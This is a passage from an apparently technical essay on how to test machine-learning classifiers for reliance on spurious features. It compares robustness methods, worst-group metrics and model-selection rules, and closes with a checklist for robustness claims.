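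The evidence doesn't establish that harmful shifts are rare, either. If the 172 pairs were independent draws from the shifts that occur in practice, finding no falling trend would put the true share of harmful shifts below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. But the pairs come from only ten tasks and share many datasets. With ten independent draws, the upper limit would be 26%, and with 16, the number of tasks in Nastl and Hardt's study, it would be 17%. The datasets also aren't a random sample from practice. Wenzel and colleagues say that trade-offs may exist, but they suspect that these aren't very common in test sets that nobody chose adversarially.

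Developers often need to know whether a harmful shift will occur where their product is used, rather than how often such shifts occur across benchmarks. Someone who sells a collapsed-lung detector for emergency departments can foresee that the patients won't have chest tubes yet, so the harmful shift is the normal case for that product.

### What an average can cancel

A method that helps only under harmful shifts will gain on a few splits and may lose a little on the rest. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations* provides an example. It adds to Colored MNIST a fourth domain in which colour agrees with the label 70% of the time, and tests each method on every domain in turn, choosing models on data from the test domain. TCRI, the paper's own method, learns two sets of features and pushes them to be independent of each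 other given the label. The averages in the last column are calculated from the other four.

| Method | 90% agreement | 80% | 70% | 10% (reversed) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.8 | 74.7 | 73.3 | 16.3 | 59.3 |
| Group DRO | 71.0 | 72.2 | 70.7 | 36.4 | 62.6 |
| IRM | 49.0 | 54.2 | 50.3 | 43.8 | 49.3 |
| TCRI | 72.1 | 73.6 | 72.6 | 49.9 | 67.1 |

Group DRO gains 20 points over ERM on the reversed domain but loses 2.3 points per domain on the other three, so its average is only 3.3 points higher. If the suite had nine domains like those three, Group DRO would rank below ERM. Averaging over datasets dilutes gains in the same way on a larger scale.

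Accuracy on the worst domain can mislead as well. IRM beats ERM there by 27 points, but it scores about 50% or less nearly everywhere, as a guessing model would. TCRI's 49.9% on the reversed domain isn't evidence that it learned the digits' shapes either. In the three-domain version, TCRI and a method called ARM have almost the same average, 55.9% and 55.6%, although TCRI gets 53.0% on the reversed domain and ARM gets 10.2%. The paper treats TCRI's even scores as a sign of stability, but they range from 53% to 60% on a task where guessing gets 50%.

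When a 20% domain replaces the 70% one, the split that tests on the reversed domain is misspecified, as explained earlier. Yet ERM got only 52.6% on that split, while group DRO got 71.4%, because trained networks can fall well short of the ideal predictors that the definition compares.

### Putting the spurious feature in by hand

The most direct way to test whether a model relies on a spurious feature is to add one to real data. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) used celebrity portraits with a watermark in the corner that was bolder on most of the smiling faces. Heatmaps of the pixels behind each decision showed that a network trained to detect smiles relied on the watermark and sometimes ignored the mouth. A researcher who controls the watermark can reverse its relation to the label and train a comparison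 model on images without it.

Another way to build a test is to recombine real images. The TCRI paper sorts the classes in PACS into urban ones, such as houses and guitars, and non-urban ones, such as giraffes. In one domain the urban pictures are cartoons and the non-urban ones are paintings, a second domain reverses this, and a third contains only photographs. ERM scored 31.2% and 42.8% on the two cartoon-and-painting domains and 97.6% on photographs. Difficulty alone would push accuracy on a two-class task towards 50%, so scores below that suggest the pictures were misleading the model rather than just hard to classify.

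The weakness is that the researcher chooses the feature, usually a simple and very strong one. A method that removes a watermark may do nothing about a cue spread over the whole image. Artificial changes can also predict the effects of natural ones poorly. Wenzel and colleagues applied 17 kinds of artificial corruption to their test images, and the resulting scores added little to ID accuracy as a predictor of performance under natural shifts. They recommend against generalising from adversarially built test sets, though they think such sets are useful for documenting a particular model's weaknesses.

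### Letting events change the relation

Sometimes an event outside the researcher's control breaks a correlation. Suppose a model has learned that an order for a chest scan indicates serious lung disease, because doctors used to order scans only for serious cases. In a pandemic, a hospital might scan almost everyone with a cough, and the order would become a much weaker sign of serious disease. Researchers could then use data from before and after the change to test how much the model relies on scan orders.

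Nastl and Hardt point to two medical tasks of this type where earlier work suggests that causal methods could help: predicting hospital deaths across a change in the clinical record system, and predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospital. The move outside hospital would matter if, for instance, hospitals treated pneumonia patients with asthma more intensively. Those patients might then die less often, and a model could learn that asthma is protective. Using that model to decide who can stay at home would be dangerous.

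But an event like this changes many things at once. In a pandemic, the patients, the disease, the treatments and even the rules for recording a diagnosis may all change, so a drop in accuracy can't be attributed to one feature. If the meaning of the label changes, the core features also become less predictive. There is usually only one such event to study, so it is hard to tell a general weakness from an effect specific to that year.

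### Scoring the worst group

Measuring worst-group accuracy requires no new data, only labels for groups that isolate the cases where a feature is misleading. But someone has to know that feature in advance, and those groups are often tiny. In *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the smallest training group for CheXpert has 506 of 167,093 images.

Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group scores tend to have higher accuracy on a group-balanced test set but lower worst-case precision. Precision is the share of a model's predictions of a class that are correct. An invented example with 1,000 patients, 50 of them sick, shows how the worst-group score can rise while precision falls.

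| | Sick patients found | False alarms | Accuracy in the worse class | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious model | 25 | 25 | 50% | 50% |
| Eager model | 40 | 190 | 80% | 17% |

The eager model looks far more robust when judged by the worst-class figure, but five of every six patients it flags are healthy. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to patients after they are flagged.

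### Varying the models on purpose

An audit based on the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy needs models that differ in how much they use the suspected feature, as the two-feature example showed. Nastl and Hardt got such models by training on different sets of columns. With images, a researcher could train some networks on data with random colours or backgrounds.

This only works for features that someone has thought of. Removing the feature may also remove useful information, for example where colour partly determines the class, and then the comparison model is worse than a true core-only predictor. A falling trend among specially made models, such as the penalised classifiers on Camelyon17, doesn't show that developers would find one among the models they normally choose from, so the audit should report the correlation for ordinary models separately.

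### How a selection rule can undo the test

Even a well-specified test gives little information about a method if the selection rule discards the method's best models, as training-domain validation did with IRM on Colored MNIST in DomainBed. In the TCRI paper, TCRI's lead over IRM on the reversed domain shrinks from 43 points to about five when every method's models are selected using data from the test domain.

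For its main results, the TCRI paper selects its own models by how independent the two sets of features are. This rule has a weakness too, since a feature that never changes is independent of everything. One version of TCRI scored 62.8%, 62.3% and 65.0% on the rearranged PACS domains, with standard errors of at most 0.4. IRM, selected by a different rule, also scored 62.8% on the first domain. Most likely, both models classified almost every picture as urban.

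Yang and colleagues tested different rules for picking a model on six datasets where the developer has no group labels. They measured how many percentage points of worst-group accuracy each rule lost compared with always picking the best model.

| Select the model with the highest | CelebA (portraits) | CheXpert | CivilComments | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the worst class | 5.0 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
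| Class-balanced accuracy | 4.4 | 1.3 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| AUC | 12.2 | 10.4 | 8.2 | 8.4 |
| Overall accuracy | 18.6 | 30.9 | 13.7 | 15.0 |

Selecting models by their worst-class accuracy gives up very little, which is useful because every developer has class labels. But it depends on the errors falling mostly in one class. If 95% of the validation images in each class follow the shortcut, a model that uses only the shortcut scores 95% in both classes, and worst-class accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

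Delzer and Bender kept the spurious correlation in their validation data, as would happen in practice, and found that model selection became unreliable. This is because few validation images go against the shortcut. If 5% of 200 images do, split evenly between two classes, each class has only five of them. For a model with a true accuracy of 70% on such a group, the standard error of its measured accuracy is about 20 points.

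### What correction methods achieve

Some methods do beat ERM where spurious features are known to matter. Yang and colleagues compared 20 methods on 12 datasets with 16 hyperparameter trials each, training over 10,000 models. These are worst-group accuracies on the four datasets they list as having spurious correlations, when no method has group labels for training or model selection.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift (cats and dogs) | CXRMultisite (chest X-rays) |
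|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.1 | 57.6 | 82.1 | 50.1 |
| Mixup | 77.5 | 57.8 | 79.0 | 50.1 |
| JTT | 71.2 | 48.3 | 82.6 | 57.9 |
| Group DRO | 73.1 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 59.2 |
| CRT | 76.3 | 69.6 | 83.1 | 61.8 |
| DFR | 89.0 | 73.7 | 81.4 | 60.8 |

JTT trains a model, then trains again with more weight on the examples the model got wrong. CRT and DFR keep the features ERM learned and retrain only the last layer on balanced data. DFR's gain of 20 points on Waterbirds suggests that the ERM network had already learned to recognise the birds but gave the background too much weight.

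The gains depend on the type of shift. Retraining the last layer on balanced data added 8.1 points on average under spurious correlations and 11.9 when some classes were rare. It added nothing when some kinds of example were rare regardless of class, and lost 0.4 points when the test contained kinds that were missing from training. An average over all 12 datasets hides these differences. Group DRO leads ERM by 4.6 points on that average, but more than half of the lead comes from CheXpert, which Yang and colleagues classify as having imbalances, not a spurious correlation.

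Delzer and Bender set a harder task, with little data and an extremely strong shortcut. They compared group DRO and DFR with three methods that use explanations of a network's decisions. One of these, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), changes images just enough to flip the network's decision and adds the altered images to the training data. The explanation-based methods generally did better, CFKD most consistently. CFKD was also the only one of the five that didn't need group labels. Software that groups images by their heatmaps can supply these labels, but it struggled with complex features and very small groups.

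The comparison is less reliable because Bender also led the work that introduced CFKD, and because the study applied group DRO to networks that had already learned the shortcut, whereas developers normally use it from the start of training. The finding that group labels are hard to get is more reliable, since it would hold whichever method ranked first.

### What a robustness claim should report

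- The claim should name the feature or type of shift it concerns, and say how that feature's relation to the label changes between training and test.
- Every split needs its own ID and OOD score next to the average, for the new method and for an ERM baseline with the same network, pretraining and tuning effort.
- Readers need to know which data chose the final model, and whether anyone used group labels or examples from the test domain.
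- The scores of a model that always gives the same answer and, where one can build it, of a model that can't use the spurious feature show whether an even or high worst-group score means anything.
- Worst-group accuracy should come with the size of the group, its margin of error and the model's precision.
- If the argument rests on a correlation between ID and OOD accuracy, the report should describe the models behind it and how they differ in their use of the suspected feature.
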